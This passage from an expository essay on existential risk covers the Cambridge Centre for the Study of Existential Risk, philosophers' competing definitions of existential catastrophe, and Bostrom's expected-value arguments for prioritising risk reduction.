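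Avin and his colleagues also hoped to find scenarios that specialists would overlook. They thought a full list of plausible disasters required studying "the interplay between many interacting critical systems and threats", which no single discipline does. The classification doesn't include probabilities, so it can't determine which danger should get money first. It also suits dangers that don't react to what people do, such as volcanoes, better than terrorists or hostile machines, which could look for whichever system people had left undefended.

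It is also hard to predict when a system will fail. Rees told his Templeton interviewer that a pandemic could cause social breakdown once it overwhelmed hospitals, perhaps when only 0.1% of people were ill, because people now expect treatment. A few years later, COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in several countries, but their societies mostly held together.

### What the university claims credit for

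The account that follows comes from *Existential Risk*, a case study of CSER's work that the University of Cambridge submitted under philosophy to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. In this periodic national assessment, British universities have to show that their research has effects outside academia, and the results influence how much public money they receive. Cambridge therefore had good reason to make the effects of CSER's work look large.

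CSER's most concrete claim to influence concerns Parliament. In the *Futures* special issue, Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, and two co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. They launched one in January 2018, and CSER provided its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator said it would not exist without the centre's research. Lord Bird, who became co-chair in 2019, said the same of his campaign for a Future Generations Bill, which CSER researchers helped draft. The coordinator's claim is credible because the path from the paper to the group is easy to trace. But all-party groups are informal and can't make law, and the bill Cambridge described was only a draft.

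The claims about AI are harder to judge. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, CSER, FHI and other contributors suggested that laboratories might sometimes need to assess the risks before publishing their results. Early in 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its work, and Cambridge presented this as following the recommendation. The timing fits, but OpenAI might have made the same decision without the report.

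Cambridge also claimed some influence on *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. After the Vatican workshop, Dasgupta spoke to the Pope and encouraged him to raise climate change in his speeches. Dasgupta was a leading author of the Vatican report that, by Cambridge's account, partly informed the encyclical. He was already an eminent economist, and CSER had no postdocs at the time, so the centre may have added little to what he could have done alone.

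The submission also reports more than 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors. These figures measure the centre's activity, but not what anyone did differently as a result.

### Oxford and Cambridge compared

| | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Bostrom, with money from James Martin | Price, Tallinn and Rees |
| Important early funders | Martin's school and the European Union | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
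| Typical work | New concepts and arguments | Expert workshops and work across disciplines |
| Teaching | Staff did not have to teach | A master's degree, added later |
| Place in the university | Faculty of Philosophy | Institute for Technology and Humanity, since 2023 |
| Status in 2026 | Closed since April 2024 | Open |

Bostrom had tried to free his researchers from academic routine. Price and Rees, who already had senior positions, used ordinary academic methods, such as advisory boards, conferences and special issues of journals. They also lacked Bostrom's background in transhumanism. Price said he was not involved in that movement, although he thought links between brains and computers might enrich people's lives.

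The two centres also differed in their ethics. Bostrom argued for prioritising existential risk mainly because of the future that humanity would lose. The Cambridge staff had more varied concerns. In the Templeton interviews, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a definition very close to Bostrom's, Price's included a return to the dark ages, and Rees did not want to "go into semantics too much". Catherine Rhodes, who managed the project, said she was motivated partly by the suffering of billions of people during a disaster, even if humanity survived it. This variety made room for people who reject total utilitarianism, but it also left the centre without a single standard for deciding which risks matter most.

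CSER's research made particular use of structured expert elicitation, in which researchers question specialists using a set procedure designed to control for bias. This should be more reliable than the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, but it is still limited by what the specialists know.

The two centres differed only in emphasis, since they shared people and projects. Bostrom advised CSER's Templeton project, Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked at both, and FHI's later teams also worked on policy.

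### A new director and a master's degree

CSER has outlived FHI, but its future has also been uncertain. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Leverhulme Centre and a centre for human-inspired AI. CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would become its director in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant that allowed CSER to offer the post for five years.

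Connelly stayed for about eighteen months before returning to Columbia to lead its work on AI. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* advertised for a successor to serve for one year from January 2025. The centre hoped to make the post permanent if its new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, succeeded. The new director would have to raise money and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". A successful degree brings in students and fees, which gives a university a practical reason to keep a centre.

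S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She studies nuclear war, climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She was still director in 2026, after the original year had passed. By then the University of Cambridge was recruiting an assistant professor to do research at CSER and teach on the master's degree, starting by September 2026. In April the centre advertised a job on the Evidence Exchange, a publicly funded programme to give civil servants better access to academic research.

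Nuclear war has become more prominent in the centre's work. Price had called it a very serious risk but not one of CSER's central concerns, because the founders had focused on less studied technologies. In May 2026, as Amadae warned that a new arms race might be under way, Cambridge and Helsinki launched an open course on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes the course's free textbook. Amadae said many people would be willing to help create a better future but don't know how, and that the hardest part is overcoming the belief that nothing can change.

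## What counts as an existential catastrophe?

Price had been content to leave the line between existential and merely catastrophic risks blurred, but several Oxford philosophers tried to draw it precisely. If existential risks deserve special priority, people need to know whether they include a tyranny that might one day fall, or a comfortable society that never changes.

### Bostrom's second definition

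In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) reworded the definition he had given ten years earlier. In the new version, an existential risk is one that could bring a premature end to all intelligent life that began on Earth, or could lead to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Later writers usually quote this version, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2013.

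Bostrom added "premature" because the laws of physics prevent life from continuing for ever. He counted it as a success if humanity died out only when the universe ran down, having achieved a reasonably large part of what it could. He added "desirable" because a civilisation can be immensely powerful and do nothing worthwhile with its power.

Bostrom also changed the grid he used to sort risks. In 2002 its widest scope was "global", which did not distinguish disasters that harm only people now living from those that also harm later generations. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) describes the version in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where existential risks affect every generation that could come to exist. In 2013 Bostrom separated harms to many generations from "pan-generational" harms, which affect all or nearly all generations. In this version, existential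 risks are both pan-generational and "crushing", and a crushing harm kills people or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life.

The bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002 had depended on whether humanity became posthuman. Bostrom now used technological maturity as the dividing line, a state in which productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest feasible. A mature civilisation need not use all its abilities, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them if it chose to. He gave four new classes:

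- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. The future might be poor from the start, or begin well and be bound to decay.
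- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

One example of flawed realisation is the outcome Leslie had feared, in which machines without consciousness replace people. Bostrom thought subsequent ruination needed little attention now, because people alive today can do nothing about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition, and because a civilisation spread over many planets could survive a disaster on any one of them.

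Observers could in principle identify the first two classes without making a moral judgement, because they only need to know whether humanity has died out or stopped short of maturity. The other two require a view about what makes a future good. Badness is not part of the definition, so Bostrom accepted the odd consequence that early extinction counts as an existential catastrophe even on a moral theory that makes it fairly harmless. Endless stagnation also counts, however happy people are. Counting a contented but stagnant society fits his four classes better than the wording of his definition, since such a society has lost "desirable" development only if maturity would have been better.

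### A tyranny with even odds

Two of Bostrom's colleagues at FHI, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), looked for a more precise definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They began with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They then imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades, and everyone dies. By the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although most of the damage came when the regime became inescapable.

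Bostrom's wording gives the right answer here, but it is less clear what to say if people have a slight chance of escape. Anyone worried about existential catastrophe would want to prevent the takeover, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees. On their definition, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value".

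An example with numbers shows the difference. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, an endless tyranny is worth nothing, and there are no other dangers. A tyranny then takes over the world. It has a 50% chance of never ending and a 50% chance of falling early enough that little is lost:

(50% × 0) + (50% × 100) = 50

The takeover has halved the expected value of the future. If half is a "large fraction", Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the takeover as an existential catastrophe on the first day, whatever happens afterwards. Bostrom counts it as one only if the tyranny never ends. If the tyranny falls after thirty years, then by his definition humanity faced a serious existential risk and was lucky to avoid a catastrophe.

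This disagreement should make little practical difference, because preventing the takeover is worth the same amount either way. Bostrom would describe the takeover as a 50% risk of losing 100, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would describe it as a loss of 50 in expected value.

If the tyranny falls, expected value rises from 50 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called this an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They suggested that the origin of life may have been one. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, expected value falls from 50 to zero, which is a second existential catastrophe.

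In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, an online discussion of the paper, readers tested the definition on the Toba eruption. One suggested that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans had survived. Another doubted, given the state of the world today, that the eruption had destroyed most of the expected value. But humanity's later success doesn't settle the matter, because the definition depends on the odds just after the eruption. If the survivors had only a 20% chance of lasting and were lucky, Toba was still an existential catastrophe on this definition.

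### Back to potential

Ord (2020) returned to a shorter definition in *The Precipice*, where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He did not need to mention extinction separately, because extinction also destroys that potential. He sorted the possibilities by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation in a terrible form, which he called an unrecoverable dystopia.

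In passages quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord counted humanity's potential as destroyed when "very little remains" of it, even if there was a remote chance of recovery. He deliberately left the thresholds vague. By this standard, a tyranny with a 1% chance of escape is an existential catastrophe when it begins, but the tyranny with even odds of escape is not yet one. Ord's book is therefore stricter than the paper he wrote with Cotton-Barratt, at least if half counts as a large fraction.

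Ord also chose not to define exactly how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, took up that question in a 2024 article for *The Monist*. She considered three meanings in the working paper, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023).

If potential means the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing could destroy it, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely fluctuation of matter could put humanity back together. A tyranny with a 1% chance of escape would not count as an existential catastrophe either, because the best possible future would be as good as it was before.

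Second, "potential" could mean the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. Greaves rejected this meaning because in many of the worst scenarios, including tyrannies, the problem is that people do not act well. That leaves ordinary expected value, and Greaves concluded that it is clearer to drop "potential" from the official definition, although she did not consider her arguments conclusive.

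Greaves's argument against the first meaning is strong. The second deserves more defence, because Convergence Analysis, a research group, distinguishes losing potential from keeping it and never using it well. A country, for example, might have all the resources it needs and predictably waste them. People who care about that distinction have a reason to keep the word "potential", but Greaves could reply that they should fear both outcomes equally if they lead to the same poor future.

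Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She thought "a large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. The tyranny with even odds would not count at 90%. At 50% it would narrowly miss, because her formula requires the loss to exceed the threshold, but it would count if the odds were slightly worse.

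### Whose potential, and by which values?

As in 2002, Bostrom counted all intelligent life from Earth, because he saw no reason to think that value follows the boundaries of a biological species. In his view, permanently preventing people from changing into something else might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Ord also included any new moral agents that humans create, but for a different reason. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, another Convergence Analysis article, quotes his observation that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If they fail, nobody may be left to work towards what is best, which for Ord included the good that people could do for animals and other beings as well as for one another.

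Greaves's definition of extinction includes the word "sentient" as well as "intelligent". Machines that feel nothing could still be intelligent and come from Earth. If they replaced humans, humanity might survive in them on Bostrom's definition, and the disaster would be a flawed realisation, whereas on Greaves's definition it would be extinction. She added that even this need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines later created huge numbers of other beings with good lives.

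Defining an existential catastrophe by the potential for value in the whole universe would avoid the question of whose potential counts. *Are existential risks just about humanity* rejects this definition because the death of every human might then not count as an existential catastrophe if another intelligent species evolved later or aliens made good use of the same part of space. The article instead accepts the odd result that an existential catastrophe might turn out not to be very bad.

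Agreeing on the values themselves is harder. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, so people with different ethical views can use the same words but disagree about which futures are disasters. Greaves gives the examples of people who think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness and people who think humans do more harm to animals than good. Either group might welcome an early extinction but still fear a permanent tyranny.

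Given such uncertainty, Bostrom argued that people should treat a future as an existential risk if they reasonably judge that it might be ruinous, even if it would in fact be fine. He imagined a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Everyone might agree on a wish and still choose a dismal future that looked wonderful at the time. Ord called such futures "desired dystopias", and his examples include a world permanently committed to one fundamentalist religion. Bostrom's caution is sensible before an irreversible choice, but it lengthens the list of possible existential risks with every unsettled question in ethics, and he had no general method for deciding which moral doubts to take seriously.

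### How long is permanent?

Greaves used a deliberately unrealistic story to explain why she included permanence. This century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in torment. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but the future after 2200 is unaffected. Greaves thought it reasonable to leave this case out, because the dangers that worry researchers affect the whole future.

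Hardly any bad state would last for ever. If a stagnant society has a 1% chance of escaping stagnation in each century, it has a 37% chance of still being stuck after 10,000 years and about a 0.004% chance after 100,000. Bostrom recognised this problem. He thought that the longer the period, the more likely a society is either to advance to maturity or to fall into a collapse that may end in extinction. His test is whether it ever reaches maturity before it dies out. A delay of several million years would be "brief" compared with the time available.

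That makes stagnation much harder to bring about than it sounds. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why people would not rebuild. Bostrom suggested that the disaster might destroy some critical resource, the human gene pool might degenerate, or tiny groups might know how to bring down any civilisation that arose. A world regime might prevent change through constant surveillance and drugs that control behaviour.

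Greaves requires the loss to be permanent, but she seems to mean the loss of expected value, judged at the time of the catastrophe. On the day of the takeover, the expected value of everything after the year 3000 is half what it was, and so is that of everything after 5000. On this reading, the requirement avoids the problem with Bostrom's wording, because the expected loss is permanent even if the tyranny later falls and the actual loss turns out to be temporary. Greaves also says that an unlikely escape could be a eucatastrophe following an existential catastrophe, which supports this reading.

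### Compared with what?

A fraction of the future's value can be measured only from an agreed zero point. Greaves sets zero at the value of a world in which humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. Suppose that the future is worth 100 with humans and 40 without them, because animals or distant aliens would still have good lives. Humanity's contribution is then 60. An event that lowers the total from 100 to 60 destroys 40% of all value but two-thirds of humanity's contribution, so it passes a 50% threshold on Greaves's measure. This baseline also allows for losses of more than 100%, if the future becomes worse than extinction.

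The calculation works only if extinction is bad. Someone who thinks the world would be better without humans would consider humanity's contribution negative and see no reason to protect a large fraction of it. Greaves acknowledged this and said that such people would need a different benchmark.

The best possible future is a much more demanding baseline. Suppose a society's future is worth 1, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading through the galaxy, which would make its future worth 1,000. If it loses that chance, the value of its best possible future falls by 99.9%, but its expected value falls by only about 9%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that using this baseline turns every failure to achieve something wonderful into a catastrophe, and they found it more natural to reserve the word for events that make things worse.

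Expected value has its own drawback. Suppose that freedom is worth 100, a permanent tyranny 10 and extinction nothing. If people think freedom and tyranny are equally likely, the expected value is 55, and the tyranny's arrival destroys 82% of it. If the evidence already makes tyranny 99% likely, the expected value is only 10.9, and the tyranny's arrival destroys about 8% of it. The same tyranny is therefore an existential catastrophe only in the first case. Usually one can say that the real catastrophe was some earlier event that made the tyranny so likely. But if the prospects were poor from the beginning, there was no such event, and humanity could end up in a terrible future without ever suffering an existential catastrophe.

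### Causing a disaster and revealing one

The definitions based on expected value classify an event by what it makes likely. Greaves also considered a definition based only on what actually follows. In her example, you help someone across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world tyranny. Under this definition, helping someone across the road was an existential catastrophe. This sounds strange, but she pointed out that it does no practical harm, since nobody could have predicted the result and not helping might have been just as disastrous.

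A definition based on expected value avoids that oddity but introduces another. Suppose a dictatorship already rules the world, and people think there is a 10% chance that its technology makes it impossible to overthrow. If freedom is worth 100 and endless dictatorship is worth nothing, the expected value is 90. A leaked document then proves that nobody can overthrow the dictatorship. If people revise their estimate in light of the document, the expected value falls from 90 to zero, so the leak seems to be the existential catastrophe. Greaves thought it more natural to say that the catastrophe had happened earlier and the leak only revealed it.

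To get this result, she asked what would change if the leak happened while everything it did not cause stayed the same. A leak can't make a regime harder to overthrow, so the expected value stays at 90. The original takeover could affect the prospects for freedom, so it can still count as an existential catastrophe. Philosophers call this way of shifting probabilities counterfactual imaging. They draw the same distinction between evidence and cause when they debate whether to choose an action because it is evidence of a good result or because it helps cause one.

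The choice of probabilities also matters. Greaves preferred the probabilities that the available evidence supports, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. If the laws of physics determine the whole future, the objective chance of every event is already zero or one, and nothing can change it. Greaves thought there might still be real chances at the level of ordinary events. President Kennedy, for example, put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". She preferred to rely on evidence because it is hard to say which level of description should supply such figures.

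All these philosophers wrote about events, but a future can also deteriorate without any single catastrophe. If each of twenty setbacks destroys 10% of the remaining expected value, only about 12% is left at the end, but none of the setbacks is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2025) makes a related distinction for artificial intelligence, between a "decisive" path to existential catastrophe through a sudden disaster and an "accumulative" one through gradual damage. The best solution is probably to treat the whole series as one long event, but somebody then has to decide where it begins and ends.

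Ord dated a slow disaster to its point of no return, which for climate change could come within the next hundred years even if people died much later. He also thought a catastrophe might involve no visible destruction. A child whose parents decide not to educate them may feel no immediate harm but can suffer severely in the long term, and a civilisation that irrevocably gave up technological progress might face a similar loss.

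### The definitions compared

None of these philosophers discussed all five cases below, so some entries are inferences from their wording. In the fourth case, the tyranny has just begun and has a 50% chance of never ending.

| Case | Bostrom (2013) | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | Yes | Yes, if the future was worth having | Yes | Yes, if extinction is bad |
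| Collapse followed by recovery | No | Only if recovery had looked unlikely | Only if recovery had been a remote chance | Only if recovery had looked unlikely enough |
| Unending stagnation in comfort | Yes, if it falls short of technological maturity | Yes, if most expected value lay beyond it | Yes, if humanity's potential was far greater | Yes, if most expected value lay beyond it |
| Tyranny with even odds | Only if it never ends | Yes, if half is a large fraction | No, too much hope remains | No at a 90% threshold, borderline at 50% |
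| Flourishing non-human successors to humanity | No | No | No | No |

The agreement in the last row depends on the word "flourishing". People who doubt that digital minds can be conscious, or who value the survival of humans for its own sake, would classify many such futures differently. The stagnation row also depends on a judgement about values, except under Bostrom's definition, which uses technological maturity as the test.

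### Why some researchers use other terms

Extinction is much easier to recognise than lost potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended saying "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because everyone understands it, while "existential risk" is jargon. They also suggested to Greaves that a definition without moral terms might be useful because scientists in some fields avoid explicit value judgements and may find a plainly physical outcome easier to discuss. Greaves was not convinced that this justified a new definition, since the existing one based on extinction leaves out too much.

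Researchers who study how to prevent disasters often find it more convenient to focus on extinction. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) asked how a danger first causes damage, how it grows into a global catastrophe, and how it then reaches everyone. Each stage offers a chance to stop it, through prevention, response or resilience. The last stage would be harder to apply to a dystopia, where everyone may be alive and the damage is what they can no longer do. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, covers only existential risks related to extinction, so it uses the two terms interchangeably.

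Recent work on AI does not share one vocabulary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts Ord's definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates mass death, the collapse of civilisation, biological extinction and permanent loss of human control, because they differ in their causes and in what remains afterwards. It classifies biological extinction as existential only on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end with the species.

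Some critics object to the concept of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the field's dominant approach defines it by the loss of vast value instead of by human extinction. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes nearly the opposite objection, that the standard terms draw people away from calculating expected value. The second objection has some merit. If the threshold is a loss of 50% of expected value, an event that destroys 51% is existential and one that destroys 49% is not, though the two are almost equally bad.

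The term "global catastrophic risk" avoids arguments about potential by setting a lower bar. *Extinction of the human species* compares Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of ten million deaths or $10 trillion with the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The Second World War killed tens of millions, so it meets only the first threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sets the bar for a catastrophic risk lower still, at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

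The broader term, "global catastrophic risk", suits researchers who work on famine or pandemics, because they can measure deaths and don't have to decide what humanity might become. It also lets them include disasters that humanity would recover from. Bostrom worried that money meant for reducing existential risk would go mainly to global catastrophic risks that posed little or no threat to humanity's long-term future.

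Writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably, or confuse the risk of an event with the event itself. Convergence Analysis points to a paper in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the chance of certain pandemics "causing an existential risk" at one in ten thousand. They presumably meant an existential catastrophe, since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction.

Many researchers treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls them a subset of catastrophic risks. This classification fits nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It is doubtful for a comfortable society that permanently gives up further progress, because that outcome might cause no deaths or damage and so meet none of the thresholds based on deaths or financial losses.

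## Why did the founders rank existential risk above other problems?

Bostrom argued that people who want to do the most good should put reducing existential risk ahead of every other cause, including poverty and disease. His argument depends on how many people the future could contain. Sagan had put the number at 500 trillion. Bostrom's lowest estimate was twenty times as large, and his highest had more than fifty digits.

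### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the starlight that now shines on nothing. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around an average one:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ people

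If the supercluster can support 10²³ people at a time and each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling it means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means over ten trillion fewer lives.

This version was cautious because it counted only people with biological bodies. Bostrom also considered minds that run on computers. He used an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumed that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. He didn't insist on any of these figures, since the argument requires only that they be huge.

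The argument does require that the extra lives be worth living, that their value add up, and that lives matter equally whenever they occur. It works the same way if friendship, beauty or noble character counts as well as pleasure. Bostrom thought the conclusion would hold under some discounting of future goods, but it can't hold under much. At a constant 5% a year, the rate in Posner's example, 10⁵² lives beginning 2,500 years from now would count for less than one life today. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they think a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs.

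### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, even though, on these figures, a discovery that brought settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of the total, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk that nobody ever settles it. A delay of ten years wastes only a hundred-millionth of the total.

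Bostrom therefore concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the value that extinction would destroy. Bostrom had used it to mean the value lost through delay, which he thought mattered far less than the loss from extinction.

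A new technology can remove dangers as well as create them, so the comparison doesn't show that slower progress is safer. Bostrom had argued a year earlier that an early superintelligence could help protect humanity from nanotechnology. Even if every number in the paper is right, readers still have to judge, for each technology, whether developing it faster would increase the risk.

### Maxipok

In a 2013 article, Bostrom restated this priority as the maxipok rule: "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

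The rule is a shortcut for maximising expected value. If nearly all the value at stake depends on whether a catastrophe happens, someone comparing two projects can ask which one lowers the risk more and ignore their other effects. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims. He meant it only for actions motivated by impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, so a parent who stays at home with a sick child isn't breaking it. But he thought altruism was too scarce to waste on projects that merely feel good.

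Bostrom also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, since vacuum decay might already be on its way from a distant galaxy. The worst outcome of every option is therefore imminent extinction. Bostrom concluded that maximin would favour whatever is best in the time left, which implies that everyone ought to start partying.

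### A missing factor of ten billion

Bostrom supported the rule with new estimates. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live on it at any time, each for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. He estimated that there would be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if humanity also settles space and most minds run on computers.

He used the smaller figure first. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is a hundred times a million, as the article correctly states. For the larger figure, he allowed only a 1% chance that it was right, and considered a much smaller reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

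10⁵² lives × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰ expected lives

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰

10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

The article instead values the reduction at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰. This is too small by a factor of ten billion, and the same sentence appears in the version published in *Global Policy*.

Readers who noticed the discrepancy in *Help me understand this expected value calculation* wondered whether Bostrom had used the old British billion, a million million. The calculation then gives 10²⁴ and the stated result becomes 10²⁶, so the two still don't match. He may have left out a second "billion", but this is a guess. With the modern billion, "a hundred billion billion times" a billion lives would be 10²⁹, which is only ten times too small.

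The correct figure makes Bostrom's case look even stronger. It is still worrying that an error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion, because readers then have little chance of noticing that one of the inputs is badly wrong.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Always maximising expected value can lead to absurd decisions. Bostrom himself illustrated this in a 2009 dialogue about Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that belief in God was a good bet. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far larger reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely he thinks the mugger is to keep his word, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and they call giving too much weight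 to tiny chances of huge rewards fanaticism.

The 2013 calculation looks uncomfortably similar, since it implies that a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk is better than saving a billion people for certain. A critic quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) complained that arguments of this kind create "a false sense of statistical precision" by attaching numbers to mere beliefs. The complaint is hard to answer for a number as small as 10⁻²⁰, because nobody could distinguish a project that lowers existential risk by that much from one that raises it by the same amount. The enormous stakes would magnify the harm from the second project as much as the benefit from the first.

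Bostrom accepted something close to this. He suggested one might argue that saving a billion lives would raise or lower existential risk by enough to matter more than the direct benefit. If so, nobody can say whether saving a billion people is good on balance without first estimating its effect on existential risk. Many readers will take this as a reason to distrust the argument.

The best reply is that the case for prevention doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thought it overconfident to call human survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. The chance of a vast future may therefore be substantial. One donor might still have only a tiny chance of affecting it, but a whole society can do much more.

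In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill asked how a society should spend its resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They used the cost-effectiveness of antimalarial bednets as a rough upper limit on how much good money can do in the near future, and argued that reducing existential risk does more. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, a programme that cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save a trillion lives in expectation. People routinely take precautions against dangers of one in 10,000, so the argument doesn't rely on the minuscule probabilities found in Pascal's mugging. It does require evidence that the programme would cut the risk by that much, which is hard to get for an event that has never happened.

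### If only existing people count

Many philosophers deny that anyone has a duty to create happy people. In 2003, Bostrom considered a related view, that people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. He estimated that it would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. That put it on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held this view should consider existential risk very important, but might do more good by working on other problems.

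Bostrom added that medicine or nanotechnology might halt ageing soon enough for some people now alive to take part in settling space, and they could gain billions of years of life. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how poor technological forecasts have been. People who care only about those now alive would then have another reason to prevent extinction, but they would also have a reason to develop the technology quickly, because older people would die before it arrived if it were delayed.

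If 1% of the people now alive die each year, about 10% of them would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points, that would be twice as many of them as it would be expected to save. A total utilitarian would still welcome the delay, and on the earlier assumptions would accept one of up to 50 million years for the same reduction. The rule of putting safety before speed therefore depends on counting people who don't yet exist. Bostrom's 1% calculation also multiplies a small probability by an enormous reward, so the Pascal's mugging objection applies to it too.

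A more ordinary case for prevention counts only present lives. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation. Even at $50,000 a life, the value Posner used for very small risks, that is worth $400 billion. This could justify a great deal of government spending, as long as it reduced the risk by that much. But a health programme that saved nine million people for the same money would be better, so this argument isn't enough to rank existential risk above every other problem.

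Bostrom also looked for support outside utilitarianism. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for justice, knowledge and art, and who believed people owe it some loyalty. Bostrom added that the living may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but because they don't depend on counting future lives, they can't show that a minute reduction in risk is worth more than a billion lives. James Lenman, as Bostrom noted, has questioned even the milder claim that extinction is worth preventing, arguing that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided it doesn't happen too soon.

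### Thorstad's model

Bostrom's figures for the lives at stake assume that a humanity that escapes today's dangers will go on to have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad questioned this in *High risk, low reward*. His argument is unusual because it is compatible with both total utilitarianism and expected value. He used a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is:

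v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 4v, so the whole future is worth only four centuries.

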